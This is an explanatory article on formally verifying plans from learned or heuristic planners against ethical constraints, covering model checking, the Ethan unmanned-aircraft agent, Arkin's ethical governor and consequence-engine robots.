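# Checking plans from learned or heuristic planners against formal ethical constraints

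## Why check the plan instead of the planner

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that looks for actions that will reach a goal. A program that does this is a planner, and its output is a plan, usually a sequence of actions. In a very small example from *Proof-Carrying Plans* (Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick, 2020), two blocks lie on a table, the goal is to have block a on block b, and the plan is to pick up a and put it down on b. A household robot fetching a glass of water and an unmanned aircraft looking for somewhere to land after an engine failure face the same kind of problem, but their plans can reach the goal and still harm someone. For example, the robot's shortest route to the kitchen may run through the spot where a child is playing.

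Engineers can write ethical constraints in a formal language and test every plan against them before the system acts. A plan checker does this testing. It accepts, rejects or ranks candidate plans, which are plans the planner has proposed but nothing has yet accepted for execution. This leaves the planner and its flaws unchanged, but engineers often do it instead of fixing the planner because of how planners work.

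### Why planners resist verification

Many planners work by search: they start from the present state of the world, try out actions, look at the states these lead to, and continue from the most promising one. To choose that state, they use a heuristic, a function that estimates the remaining cost of reaching the goal. The best-known search algorithm, A\*, returns the lowest-cost plan provided the heuristic never overestimates, meaning h(s) ≤ h\*(s) for every state s, where h\*(s) is the true cost of the lowest-cost plan from s. This must hold in every state of every task the planner might meet, which testing on examples cannot establish. The code may also implement the algorithm incorrectly. Hill and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had fully verified a mainstream planner, and Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger (2026), in *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans*, still think that "almost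 no planner is without an error in its implementation".

Search planners are beginning to be formally verified. Behnke and colleagues proved A\* correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) had a language model write heuristics together with machine-checked proofs that they never overestimate the remaining cost. The resulting planner solved 348 of 1,170 test tasks, against 272 for Scorpion, a leading optimal planner without such proofs. But the proofs establish only that a plan is executable, reaches the goal and has the lowest possible cost, so they would not rule out the low-cost route through the child's play area.

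Learned policies are harder to check because a learned policy is typically a neural network, which maps a situation directly to an action using numerical weights, with no rules to read. Tools exist for proving properties of neural networks, and their developers compete every year, but Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call the verification of neural networks "an open problem". The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. One set of tasks covered vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models. The two networks in that set had at most 76,000 parameters, because its proposers knew such networks are hard to verify and deliberately made them shallow and narrow. Many of the properties were also limited in scope, for instance that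 changing every pixel of an image by a tiny amount leaves the network's label unchanged. Even for properties like this, on one group of image classifiers, a leading tool hit its limit of 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 questions. To verify that a robot's network never steers towards a person, someone would first need to define "person" mathematically in terms of camera pixels.

Language models add their own difficulty because they have billions of parameters and may produce a different plan each time they receive the same request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, attributes the problem to how the plan is produced. The model continues statistical patterns in its training data rather than deriving the plan by sound inference. The resulting plan can read fluently and still put a step that needs permission before the step that obtains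 it. An opaque planner is one whose workings are too complex or too poorly understood to verify directly, whether it is a neural network or a complicated heuristic search.

### Three things one might verify

A proof about the planner itself would be the strongest result, because it would cover every plan the planner produces, but for the reasons above it is usually infeasible.

Checking an individual plan is far easier than checking the planner, because a plan is a finite list of actions. A program starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action is possible there, works out the state that follows, and repeats this until the plan ends, when it checks that the goal holds. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, describe the plan as its own certificate, and planning researchers routinely pass plans to an independent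 validator. The program can also apply an ethical rule by checking at each step whether anything forbidden happens. The result applies only to that plan, and Behnke and colleagues warn specifically against concluding from a long run of valid plans that the planner is sound.

The component that chooses among plans is a separate program from the planner, and it may also contain mistakes. If its rules are explicit and few, engineers can prove before deployment that it will follow them for any set of candidate plans, even if the planner has not been verified.

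The proof, however, concerns descriptions of plans. In several designs, each candidate plan is annotated with the ethical concerns it would or might violate. An ethical concern is one thing the system should avoid, such as colliding with a person. If an annotation is missing, even a perfectly verified checker will let a harmful plan through. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) propose an "ethical arbiter" that reasons over evidence from separate modules, each responsible for one kind of ethical consideration. Engineers can then verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence, which still has to be established by other means.

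### Model checking, temporal logic and BDI agents

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification, a formal statement of what the system must do or avoid. In model checking, a program does this by exploring every state the model can reach.

Take a robot that must always stop when it sees a person. A very small model of it records two yes-or-no facts, whether the robot sees a person and whether it is moving, so there are four states. At each step the control program looks at the first fact and sets the second: if a person is in view, stop, otherwise drive. People come and go as they like, so from every state the model allows both possibilities for what the robot sees next. Temporal logic, a logic for statements about time, supplies the language for the requirement. Its main operators are "always" (□), "eventually" (◇) and "next" (○),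 and the stopping rule becomes

□ (sees_person → ○ stopped)

The property requires that whenever the robot sees a person, it has stopped at the next moment. The model checker follows all eight transitions between states. Four start with a person in view, and all four end with the robot at rest, so the property holds.

If an engineer adds a rule that sends the robot to its charger when the battery is low, and gives that rule priority over the stopping rule, the model then has three yes-or-no facts and eight states. The checker returns a counterexample, a run in which a person is in view, the battery is low and the robot drives on. A tester might never try that combination. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states the checker must cover, and thirty facts give more than a billion, so the method suits programs whose decisions depend on a modest number of discrete facts.

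The formula can also be applied to a single plan. Under the definition Dantas and colleagues use, a plan satisfies a property if the finite sequence of states and actions it produces makes the formula true. But the formula may not mean what its author intended, and a correct proof about the wrong formula gives false assurance. On one benchmark in their survey, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

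The BDI (beliefs, desires and intentions) agent is a well-developed kind of program that decides by explicit rules over discrete facts. Beliefs are the facts the program currently stores about itself and its surroundings, some of which may be false. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, give an example of such a rule. If the goal is to eat, and the agent believes that it has money and no food, it sets itself the goal of going to the shop, buys food, sets itself the goal of going home, eats, and records that it has eaten. Fisher and colleagues run such programs inside a model checker that supplies every possible combination of incoming perceptions. The number of combinations stays manageable because the agent rarely uses exact sensor readings. Lower-level control software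 reports only whether some threshold has been reached.

Fisher and colleagues verify the agent's choices, and they are open about the difference between choices and outcomes. In one example, they prove that if a search-and-rescue robot believes it can leave an area, then it believes either that it has found a survivor or that the area is empty. The robot may still drive away from someone under the rubble whom its sensors missed. If we also assume that the sensors detect people accurately, we can prove that the robot finds the survivor or the area really is empty. This is a conditional guarantee, a proof that holds only if its stated assumptions hold. Fisher and colleagues defend the approach by comparison with people, whom we regard as acting safely if they competently make the safest decision their information allows. This seems fair as a standard of blame, but people living near the robot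 will also want to know how often its sensors fail.

### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a rule that no accepted plan may break. The stopping rule above is one, and a checker can enforce it by rejecting any plan that breaks it. Rejecting plans becomes a problem when every candidate breaks some rule. An aircraft without a working engine cannot stay in the air, so rejecting every landing site may well be the worst choice. A soft constraint is a rule that a plan may break when every available alternative is worse.

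Dennis and Fisher argue that ethical reasoning reaches this point quickly, because a system that attends to several ethical considerations will eventually have to choose between them. The checker then needs an ethical policy, which orders ethical concerns by how bad it is to violate them. Ethan, a BDI agent for unmanned aircraft, uses such an ordering to rank its options. GenEth, a system that learns principles from the judgements of professional ethicists, compares two actions consideration by consideration, and might accept a large loss of privacy to avoid a small loss of patient safety. In one application, with a robot that had only six possible actions, GenEth's principle divided the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Dennis and Fisher want high standards of verification here because rules this complex can easily contain errors, both in their wording and in the code.

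Soft constraints also change what must be proved. A hard constraint requires a proof that no accepted plan breaks the rule, while a soft constraint requires a proof that the checker accepts a rule-breaking plan only when no other available plan is better. The second guarantee covers only the plans that the planner supplies, so it still holds if they are all bad and the checker picks the least bad one. Most of the systems that Dennis and Fisher surveyed could only veto or rank the underlying system's suggestions and could not ask for better ones.

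### Arkin's ethical governor

The idea of a separate component that judges whether another component's proposals are ethical began in weapons research. According to Dennis and Fisher, the ethical governor built by Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology is generally considered the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin had described the design in an earlier report and called these first steps "very preliminary", in a passage that Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

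The 2009 prototype governor sat between the software that controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft and the aircraft's weapons. When the control software proposed lethal force, the governor turned the available information into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the mission zone", and compared them with two sets of constraints. It checked the prohibitions first, and a single violation blocked the attack. If there was no violation, the attack could go ahead only if an obligation from the mission's rules of engagement called for it.

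In one simulated mission, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The control software, which the group had set to attack every identified enemy, ordered a strike. The governor blocked it because the cemetery fell under the prohibition on attacking cultural property. In another mission, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition ruled out attacking the convoy itself, so the governor searched for the least harmful combination of weapon and release position. The combination it chose spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, which the prototype's table of acceptable collateral damage permitted for a target of that importance. The governor relied mainly on vetoes, but it also weighed harms against each other after applying the hard prohibitions.

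All of this assumes that the aircraft can correctly identify what it detects. Arkin's group called it a major assumption that targets could be identified accurately "despite the fog of war", and Dennis and Fisher note that the group's test scenarios supplied the information up front. Critics have concentrated on this point. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises the question of how anyone can ensure that a war robot, governor included, classifies such situations correctly. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) argues that no known governor could make the inference needed to judge proportionality, the requirement that harm stay in proportion to the military objective. The taxi case fits that objection rather well. The governor did produce an answer about proportionality, but it used invented weapon statistics and an invented table, and the demonstration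 doesn't indicate where real figures would come from.

### Ethical constraints and safety constraints

"Do not hit a person" is both an ethical constraint and an ordinary safety constraint. The temporal-logic formula is the same under either name, and the plan checker handles it the same way. Dennis and Fisher treat safety as part of ethics because arguably all societies value human well-being, and concern for people's safety is one form of that value. Ethan's rules against colliding with people and with other aircraft are likewise both ethical and safety constraints.

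Evidence of a violation is much harder to get when a rule concerns something other than physical safety. A simulator can predict whether a robot will bump into someone, but Dennis and Fisher point out that it cannot establish whether an action threatens a person's free will, and that it is unlikely to be enough for judging what information may pass between members of a family and their carers. Many experiments with plan checkers test only rules about physical safety. Success in those experiments is good evidence that the checking works when a sensor or a simulation can detect the violation, but much weaker evidence that it works for privacy or autonomy, where producing a true annotation may be most of the problem.

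Ethical constraints can also conflict with safety. Dennis and Fisher describe a home-support robot whose owner smokes. Smoking is dangerous, but people are entitled to smoke in their own homes, so the robot might make sure the owner knows the risks and then leave the matter alone. A robot with only safety rules would have grounds to take the cigarettes away.

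## An unmanned aircraft that chooses among annotated plans

When authorities certify an ordinary aircraft, they assume that its pilot will behave decently, following the Rules of the Air but breaking them if a life depends on it. The rules require, for example, that an aircraft meeting another head-on turns right. An aircraft that flies itself has no such pilot, so its engineers have to write down in advance when it may break a rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), did this for a BDI agent that controls an unmanned aircraft, then used model checking to prove that the agent keeps to what they wrote. They made a programming language called Ethan for this purpose, and have since used the name for the agent too.

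Unlike Arkin's governor, Ethan has no hard prohibitions, because Dennis and colleagues treat every ethical concern, even "do not harm people", as a soft constraint.

### When the ordinary plans run out

A BDI agent's "plans" are rules that its programmers write in advance. Ethan starts with a library of these plans, which Dennis and colleagues presume are ethical on the grounds that engineers have already verified them against the Rules of the Air. Ethan does no ethical reasoning as long as these ordinary plans work.

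Ethan records which plans it has tried for its current goal and does not try the same one twice. When no untried plan in the library fits the situation, it sends an outside planner the goal and a list of the ethical concerns that matter in that situation. The planner returns candidate plans, each annotated with the concerns it risks violating. Ethan adds them to its library, carries out the least bad one, and moves on to the next least bad if that fails.

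In the interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), Fisher said that his group leaves planning to separate modules and keeps the deciding agent as small as possible, because proof methods work poorly on large sets of rules.

Whether an action counts as a violation depends on where the aircraft is. Moving ten metres to the left may hit someone when the aircraft is on the ground but is probably harmless when it is in the air. Dennis and colleagues therefore turn four general concerns (do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, do not damage property) into a separate list of concrete concerns for each phase of flight. Each concrete concern is ranked with a whole number, and worse violations have higher numbers. The ranked list for the current phase is Ethan's ethical policy.

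### How the ordering works

Ethan first compares two plans by the worst concern each one risks violating. The plan whose worst concern has the lower rank is more ethical. If the worst ranks are equal, the plan with fewer concerns at that rank is more ethical. If those numbers are equal too, Ethan compares the plans at the next rank down.

This can be put in one line. Let nₖ(p) be the number of concerns of rank k in the annotation of plan p. Then p is more ethical than q if

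nₖ(p) < nₖ(q) at the highest rank k where the two numbers differ.

If the plans don't differ anywhere, they are equally ethical. The published definition has two clauses, and the first has a misprint that compares one plan's concerns with themselves, but the rule given here is clearly the intended one.

A shorter summary in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (Dennis and Slavkovik, 2018) describes a slightly different tie-break, in which the plan with the fewest concerns overall wins. The two rules can select different plans. Suppose two plans both risk a violation of rank 4, and the first also risks one of rank 3 while the second also risks two of rank 1. Under the original rule, the second plan wins because it risks nothing at rank 3. Under the 2018 rule, the first wins because it has two concerns and the second has three. Anyone who wants to prove that an agent follows the policy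 must first settle which tie-break the policy uses.

### Three emergencies

Dennis and colleagues worked out three test scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. For each scenario, they wrote a stand-in for a real planner, with the candidate plans and annotations coded by hand. The table lists these plans in the order Ethan ranks them.

| Emergency | Candidate plan | Concerns at risk, with ranks |
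|---|---|---|
| Brakes fail on the runway | Turn left | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with airport hardware (2) |
| | Turn right | Damage to own aircraft (1), collision with people (3) |
| | Continue straight on | Collision with a manned aircraft (4) |
| Intruder approaches head-on | Turn left | Breach of the turn-right rule (2) |
| | Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| | Make an emergency landing | Breach of the 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |
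| Fuel runs low | Land on an empty public road | Breach of the 500-foot rule (2), damage to critical infrastructure (4) |
| | Land in a field with power lines | Damage to own aircraft (1), breach of the 500-foot rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), damage to critical infrastructure (4) |
| | Land in a field with people | Breach of the 500-foot rule (2), collision with people (5) |

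In the first scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. Ethan turns left because the most serious concern threatened there has rank 2, compared with 3 on the right and 4 straight ahead. Turning left threatens two concerns and continuing straight threatens only one, but the number of concerns matters only when the worst ranks are equal.

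The second scenario uses the whole cycle. Another aircraft, perhaps with a malicious or badly trained pilot, flies straight at Ethan's aircraft. Ethan follows its ordinary plan, turning right and waiting briefly to see whether the danger has passed, but the sensor still reports the intruder. The library contains only another right turn, which Ethan has already tried, so Ethan calls the planner and chooses a left turn from the plans it returns. The intruder matches that turn too. Both remaining plans risk a collision with an aircraft, so they tie at rank 4, and Ethan compares them at rank 3. The emergency landing threatens objects on the ground and the return to base threatens nothing, so Ethan returns to base, which works.

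When fuel runs low and Ethan cannot find a safe landing site, the field with people is the worst option because it has a rank-5 concern. The road and the field with power lines each have one rank-4 concern, damage to critical infrastructure. The field with power lines also has a rank-3 concern, so Ethan lands on the road.

### What the model checker established

Dennis and colleagues built Ethan on Gwendolen, a BDI language, because a model checker for Gwendolen programs, Agent Java PathFinder, already existed. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* reports verifying only the intruder scenario. The intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so any of the three plans might succeed or fail, and the checker explored each possibility.

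To state the properties, Dennis and colleagues had the agent keep some extra beliefs about its own choices. It believes concern(φ) when the plan it has selected risks violating φ. It believes others_violate(L) when every plan it has not yet tried risks violating at least one concern on the list L. Write φ1 for the turn-right rule, φ2 for the 500-foot rule, φ3 for collisions with objects on the ground, φ4 for collisions with aircraft, and B for "the agent believes". The four properties are:

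□ (B concern(φ1) → B others_violate(φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4))

□ (B concern(φ2) → B others_violate(φ2, φ3, φ4))

□ (B concern(φ3) → B others_violate(φ3, φ4))

□ (B concern(φ4) → B others_violate(φ4))

The last property, for example, requires that whenever Ethan selects a plan that risks hitting an aircraft, every untried plan also risks hitting one. Together, the four properties mean that Ethan never selects a plan if an untried one has a less serious worst concern. The checker verified all four, exploring 54 states and taking 21 to 25 seconds for each on a desktop computer.

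These properties do not cover the tie-break. Suppose a programming error made Ethan choose the emergency landing over the return to base after the left turn had failed. The landing needlessly threatens objects on the ground, but all four formulas would still be true because the return to base risks hitting an aircraft too. Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind can establish that Ethan always picks the most ethical option, but the four they list do not establish this.

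The 54 states also cover only three fixed plans, but an opaque planner might return any plan. Dennis and Slavkovik describe a broader check, in which the group replaced the planner with a component that generates random plans annotated with any combination of concerns. The model checker then went through all the combinations. With four concerns, a single plan can have 16 different annotations, and a set of three plans can have 4,096. This is much closer to what a plan checker should do, because the result no longer depends on which plans the planner produces.

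Dennis and Fisher (2024) also checked what the aircraft would do when low on fuel. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, they report that they added an empty field to the possible landing sites, varied which sites were available, and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if it had no empty field to land in.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the extra beliefs, which serve only the verification, are part of the running program and could in principle change what it does. In 2013 they also left open how well the method would scale. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends Gwendolen and its model checker, partly because the checker examines the same code that the agent will run, and does so before deployment, without slowing the agent down.

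### When the annotations are false

Like the proof about the search-and-rescue robot, all four formulas concern what the agent believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues explain this choice in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013). They prove □ B ¬bad, that the agent never believes something bad is happening, rather than □ ¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens. A proof about the real world would need a model of it, they argue, and the model's users and even its makers may not notice the assumptions it contains.

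The main assumption behind Ethan is that the annotations are true and complete. In the brake scenario, a planner that works from a map of the airport would miss the stray member of staff. It would annotate the right turn only with damage to the aircraft. The left turn would still carry its rank-2 concern about the runway lights, so Ethan would turn right, towards the person. All the properties would still hold, because Ethan would have chosen the most ethical plan according to the annotations.

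A false alarm can cause the same error. Suppose the planner correctly reports the person on the right but also mistakes a shadow on the left for a second person. The two turns tie at rank 3, and the runway lights make the left turn worse at rank 2, so Ethan again turns right, toward the real person.

These experiments don't show how often such errors would happen, because Dennis and colleagues wrote every annotation by hand and made sure it was correct. Dennis and Slavkovik point out that researchers in machine ethics generally assume, but seldom acknowledge, that the ethical reasoner will receive detailed and sometimes subtle information. Later robots produce their annotations by simulating each option, so researchers can at least measure the annotations' accuracy instead of assuming it. In their 2013 conclusion, Dennis and colleagues wrote that "we can be certain the agent will always make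 the most ethical choices". The abstract of the 2016 journal version, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, makes the weaker claim that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

The design also assumes that an ordinary plan does no harm as long as it appears to work. Ordinary plans carry no annotations, and Ethan uses them before it consults the planner. If turning right to avoid the intruder happened to point the aircraft at a glider, Ethan would still turn right, because the manoeuvre complies with the Rules of the Air and the ethical check applies only when the ordinary plans visibly fail.

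Ethan also needs the current phase of flight to determine which ranks apply. Dennis and colleagues assume that the designers know all the phases beforehand and that the aircraft is in only one at a time. If two phases overlap, the ranking may be incomplete. For example, if one phase ranks φ2 above φ1 and the other ranks φ3 above φ1, nothing determines whether φ2 or φ3 is worse. In *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Vivek Nallur fairly criticizes the assumption of a single foreseen context. Nallur also objects that the method assumes only one plan could apply, but this seems inconsistent with scenarios that each offer three plans.

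### A reversed ranking

The code that Dennis and colleagues printed for the brake scenario contains what looks like a slip. In their text a higher number means a worse violation, and the code for the intruder scenario follows this convention. The code for the brake scenario has the numbers the other way round:

| Concern | Rank in the text | Rank in the printed code |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to own aircraft | 1 | 4 |
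| Collision with airport hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Collision with people | 3 | 2 |
| Collision with a manned aircraft | 4 | 1 |

If Ethan applied the text's convention to the printed ranks, continuing straight on would have a worst rank of 1 and both turns would have a worst rank of 4. Ethan would therefore fly straight into the manned aircraft. Its second choice would be the turn towards the member of staff, and its last would be the left turn.

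The program that Dennis and colleagues ran probably did not have this fault. They describe the listing as abridged and report that the aircraft turned left, and Dennis gives the same result in a set of slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (2023). If the program had treated 1 as the worst rank, it would have returned to base before trying the left turn in the intruder scenario, but they report the opposite order. The two listings cannot both be right for the same program, and the brake listing contradicts the text.

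Still, the mistake is realistic. Nallur remarks that for another robot, whose ethical priorities were also coded as numbers, even a syntactically valid typo could completely reverse those priorities. The brake listing has no syntax error, and a reader could easily read it several times without noticing the mistake.

Whether a proof would catch the mistake depends on where the formulas come from. Suppose engineers verify the brake scenario and write the formulas by hand from the text, as Dennis and colleagues did for the intruder. The most serious concern gives

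□ (B concern(manned_aircraft) → B others_violate(manned_aircraft))

With the reversed ranks, Ethan selects the route straight ahead, which risks hitting the manned aircraft. Neither turn carries that risk, so the formula is false and the model checker returns a counterexample. The engineers have in effect written the order of severity twice, as numbers in the program and as lists in the formulas, and the slip makes them inconsistent.

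Now suppose that, to save work, they use a tool that builds the formulas from the ranks in the program. With those ranks the manned aircraft is the least serious concern, so its list contains all four concerns:

□ (B concern(manned_aircraft) → B others_violate(manned_aircraft, people, hardware, own_aircraft))

Every route threatens something on that list, so the formula is true. The proof correctly shows that Ethan obeys its policy, but the policy is backwards.

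In 2024, Dennis and Fisher drew a related distinction between properties that establish that the program applies its rules correctly and properties that establish that it has the right rules. To check that the rules are right, they recommend formulas about particular situations. The formula "If the left turn is available, never continue straight on" would expose the reversed ranks however the engineers had produced the other formulas, because it does not mention ranks. But someone must have thought of the situation and be sure of the right answer. Dennis and Fisher do not think it is enough for stakeholders to read and approve the rules. In one of their own projects, rules for a smart home that had seemed straightforward turned out to forbid an evacuation.

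The published ranks also contain a smaller inconsistency. In their general list of concerns, Dennis and colleagues treat damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. In the brake and low-fuel scenarios, they rank the aircraft's own safety lowest, below runway lights and objects on the ground. Either order may be reasonable (a broken runway light can endanger the next aircraft). Both lead to the same choices in all three scenarios, so checking those choices would not reveal the inconsistency. A person has to decide which order is intended, because a model checker cannot.

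### Chance, number and degree

An annotation does not include the likelihood or severity of a violation, and Dennis and colleagues state explicitly that they ignore degree. A field with one person at its far edge would get the same annotation as a field with a crowd in the middle.

Ignoring probability is probably the more serious problem. Suppose that turning left is certain to wreck the aircraft and the runway lights, while turning right would do less damage and has one chance in a million of hitting someone. Ethan turns left. Some people may accept that choice, but almost any flight has a tiny chance of hurting someone. A planner that annotated every such chance would put the gravest concern on nearly every plan, and the ordering would then depend mostly on the minor concerns. In practice the planner would need a threshold. If it were one in a thousand, a plan with a risk just below that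 would count as harmless to people, and a plan with a risk just above it would count as worse than the certain loss of the aircraft. Dennis and colleagues do not set a threshold, and did not need one because their annotations were written by hand. But a threshold would matter about as much as the ranks, and it would be in the planner, outside the part they verified.

The ordering also accepts any number of lesser violations to avoid a single graver one. Many would want this when people are weighed against property. It is less attractive with the low-fuel ranks, where damage to critical infrastructure has rank 4 and landing on an empty road counts as risking it. A plan that would wreck the aircraft, break the low-flying rule and hit objects on the ground has nothing above rank 3, so Ethan would choose it over landing on the road, however many objects it would hit.

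Dennis and Slavkovik trace Ethan's ethics to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who denied that any absolute moral theory is possible and instead proposed a set of duties, such as keeping faith and not injuring others. Ross left people to judge in each case which duty should prevail. Ethan's fixed ranks are an addition to his theory and remove most of that judgement.

Ranking concerns still has advantages. Nobody has to decide how much damage to runway lights would be as bad as a broken leg. An inspector can read the whole policy in a minute, and because the policy uses only discrete facts, a model checker can cover every case. If a designer dislikes a particular result, they can also split a concern into finer ones. The brake scenario already ranks a manned aircraft above people on the ground, and a designer could likewise rank "collide with many people" above "collide with one person". However,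 each split adds a distinction the planner must draw correctly and doubles the number of possible annotations.

Weighing probabilities properly would have been difficult with the tools of the time. Fisher told Muehlhauser in 2014 that his group could verify either an agent's reasoning or probabilities, and was still working on combining them. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher listed the severity of a violation and the uncertainty of an outcome among the things that annotations might need to include, and called the understanding of this "lacking". Dennis still listed risk and uncertainty as an open question in 2023. Severity has proved easier to handle than probability, and a later method for ranking driving trajectories measures how badly each one breaks a rule.

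### Keeping the policy from the planner

Ethan sends the planner a list of concerns without their ranks. Dennis and colleagues considered sending the whole policy and having the planner return only the most ethical plan, but decided against it because this would reveal the aircraft's policy to the planner, which might be undesirable "in some cases". They do not say which cases, but the planning service might belong to another company, or the operator might prefer not to publish what its aircraft will sacrifice first.

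The secrecy is only partial. If the planner's owner knows how the ordering works and sees the aircraft turn left when its brakes fail, the owner can infer that runway lights rank below people and manned aircraft. A few more emergencies would reveal much of the rest. Dennis and colleagues don't say so, but a better reason for the arrangement is that it keeps the choice inside the program they can verify, whereas if the planner did the ranking, the proof would have to cover the planner.

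The drawback is that, without the ranks, the planner cannot focus its search on routes that avoid the worst outcome, hitting people. It may return three routes that all endanger someone and miss a fourth that would only damage the aircraft. Ethan requests more plans only when it has no untried ones left, so it would fly the dangerous routes first, and the proof would again hold.

A planner can avoid this without learning the ranks if it searches thoroughly enough. It would have to find every minimal set of violations and return one plan for each. A set is minimal if no available plan violates fewer of those concerns and no others. The most ethical plan under any ranking has a minimal set, so the list would always include a plan as good as the best. With four concerns there are at most six such sets, but with ten there can be up to 252, and an aircraft rolling down a runway without brakes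 has only seconds for the search.

The other remedy is to give the ethical component its own planner. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019) that this component should be able to generate actions for ethical reasons, as well as evaluate the actions a goal-directed system proposes. This is because doing nothing sometimes causes harm, and a planner designed only to reach its own goal has no basis for proposing an intervention.

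## Robots that simulate each option before choosing

Ethan's programmers wrote its annotations by hand, but a robot in a real room has to produce its own. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory gave a robot a simulator to do this. Before acting, the robot simulates each option to predict where it and nearby people would end up, then compares the predicted harms. The researchers called the component that does this a consequence engine. They later worked with Dennis and Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, to verify it.

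### Keeping another robot out of a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) begins with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A robot nearby has four possible actions. It simulates each one and scores the danger to itself and to the person: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
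|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action with the lowest score for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and risks bumping into the person, because a bump would harm the person less than a fall. A robot with only a rule against collisions might have stood still and let the person fall.

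The group tested the idea with e-pucks, small wheeled robots. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. A second e-puck played the human, driving straight ahead and avoiding obstacles but unable to detect the hole. A motion-tracking system supplied each robot's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the e-puck had.

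The engine repeated its predictions every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 300 seconds of movement in each half second. That was enough to test about 30 actions, looking ten seconds ahead for each, and the group used a grid of 30 points the robot could drive to. Instead of using the simple scores above, the working robot scored each action for getting closer to its goal and, when it predicted danger to another robot, added a stronger score for getting closer to that robot.

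When the robot was alone, it always avoided the hole. With one "human" in the arena, it always arrived in time to make the human swerve away from the hole. The group then added a second human, at the same distance from the hole as the first. Over 33 runs, the robot rescued at least one human about 58 per cent of the time and both 9 per cent of the time. It rescued neither in about 14 runs. In one of these, it tried to reach both at once and was too late for either. It succeeded in other runs because the robots never started at exactly the same place and time, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one human first.

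Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two humans, but thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone whose life comes first. But the robot would probably have rescued someone more often if it had picked one human at random and stuck to its choice.

The perfect record with one human depended partly on the behaviour of the e-puck that stood in for the human. An e-puck swerves when something gets in its way, whereas a person might stop, push past or trip over the robot. The engine also assumed that the human would keep moving straight at the same speed. This was roughly true in the arena, and half-second updates corrected small errors as the robot got closer. In the blog post *On internal models part 2 ethical robot* (2014), Winfield wrote that the group had set out to test a consequence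 engine and "ended up building a minimally ethical robot". He did not claim that an ethicist would call it ethical.

### A proof on a grid of 25 squares

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, tried to prove that a robot of this kind makes the right choices. They used Agent Java PathFinder, the model checker that had verified Ethan. The checker works only on Java programs with a finite number of states, so they rewrote the engine in Java and replaced the arena with a 5×5 grid. The hole was in the middle, and the robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole.

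They also replaced the summed scores with two filters. The engine first keeps only the actions with the lowest total danger to humans, and then, among these, the ones with the lowest danger to the robot. The robot takes whichever remaining action brings it closest to its goal. Under this rule, no gain for the robot can make up for extra danger to a human. With summed scores, it could, unless the programmer chose the weights carefully.

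The checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal. It could not confirm that the humans never fell into the hole, because in the model they sometimes do. In some states the hole lies directly between the robot and a human about to fall, so the robot would fall in before reaching them. Dennis and colleagues therefore proved the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them, it never later believes that the human has fallen in.

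They proved this for both humans, which is surprising, because both may walk towards the hole at the same time and the robot can reach only one of them. The proof succeeded because of an accident of the layout. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. Whenever both humans then moved towards the hole, the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The robot had no safe path to that human, so the property did not require it to intervene.

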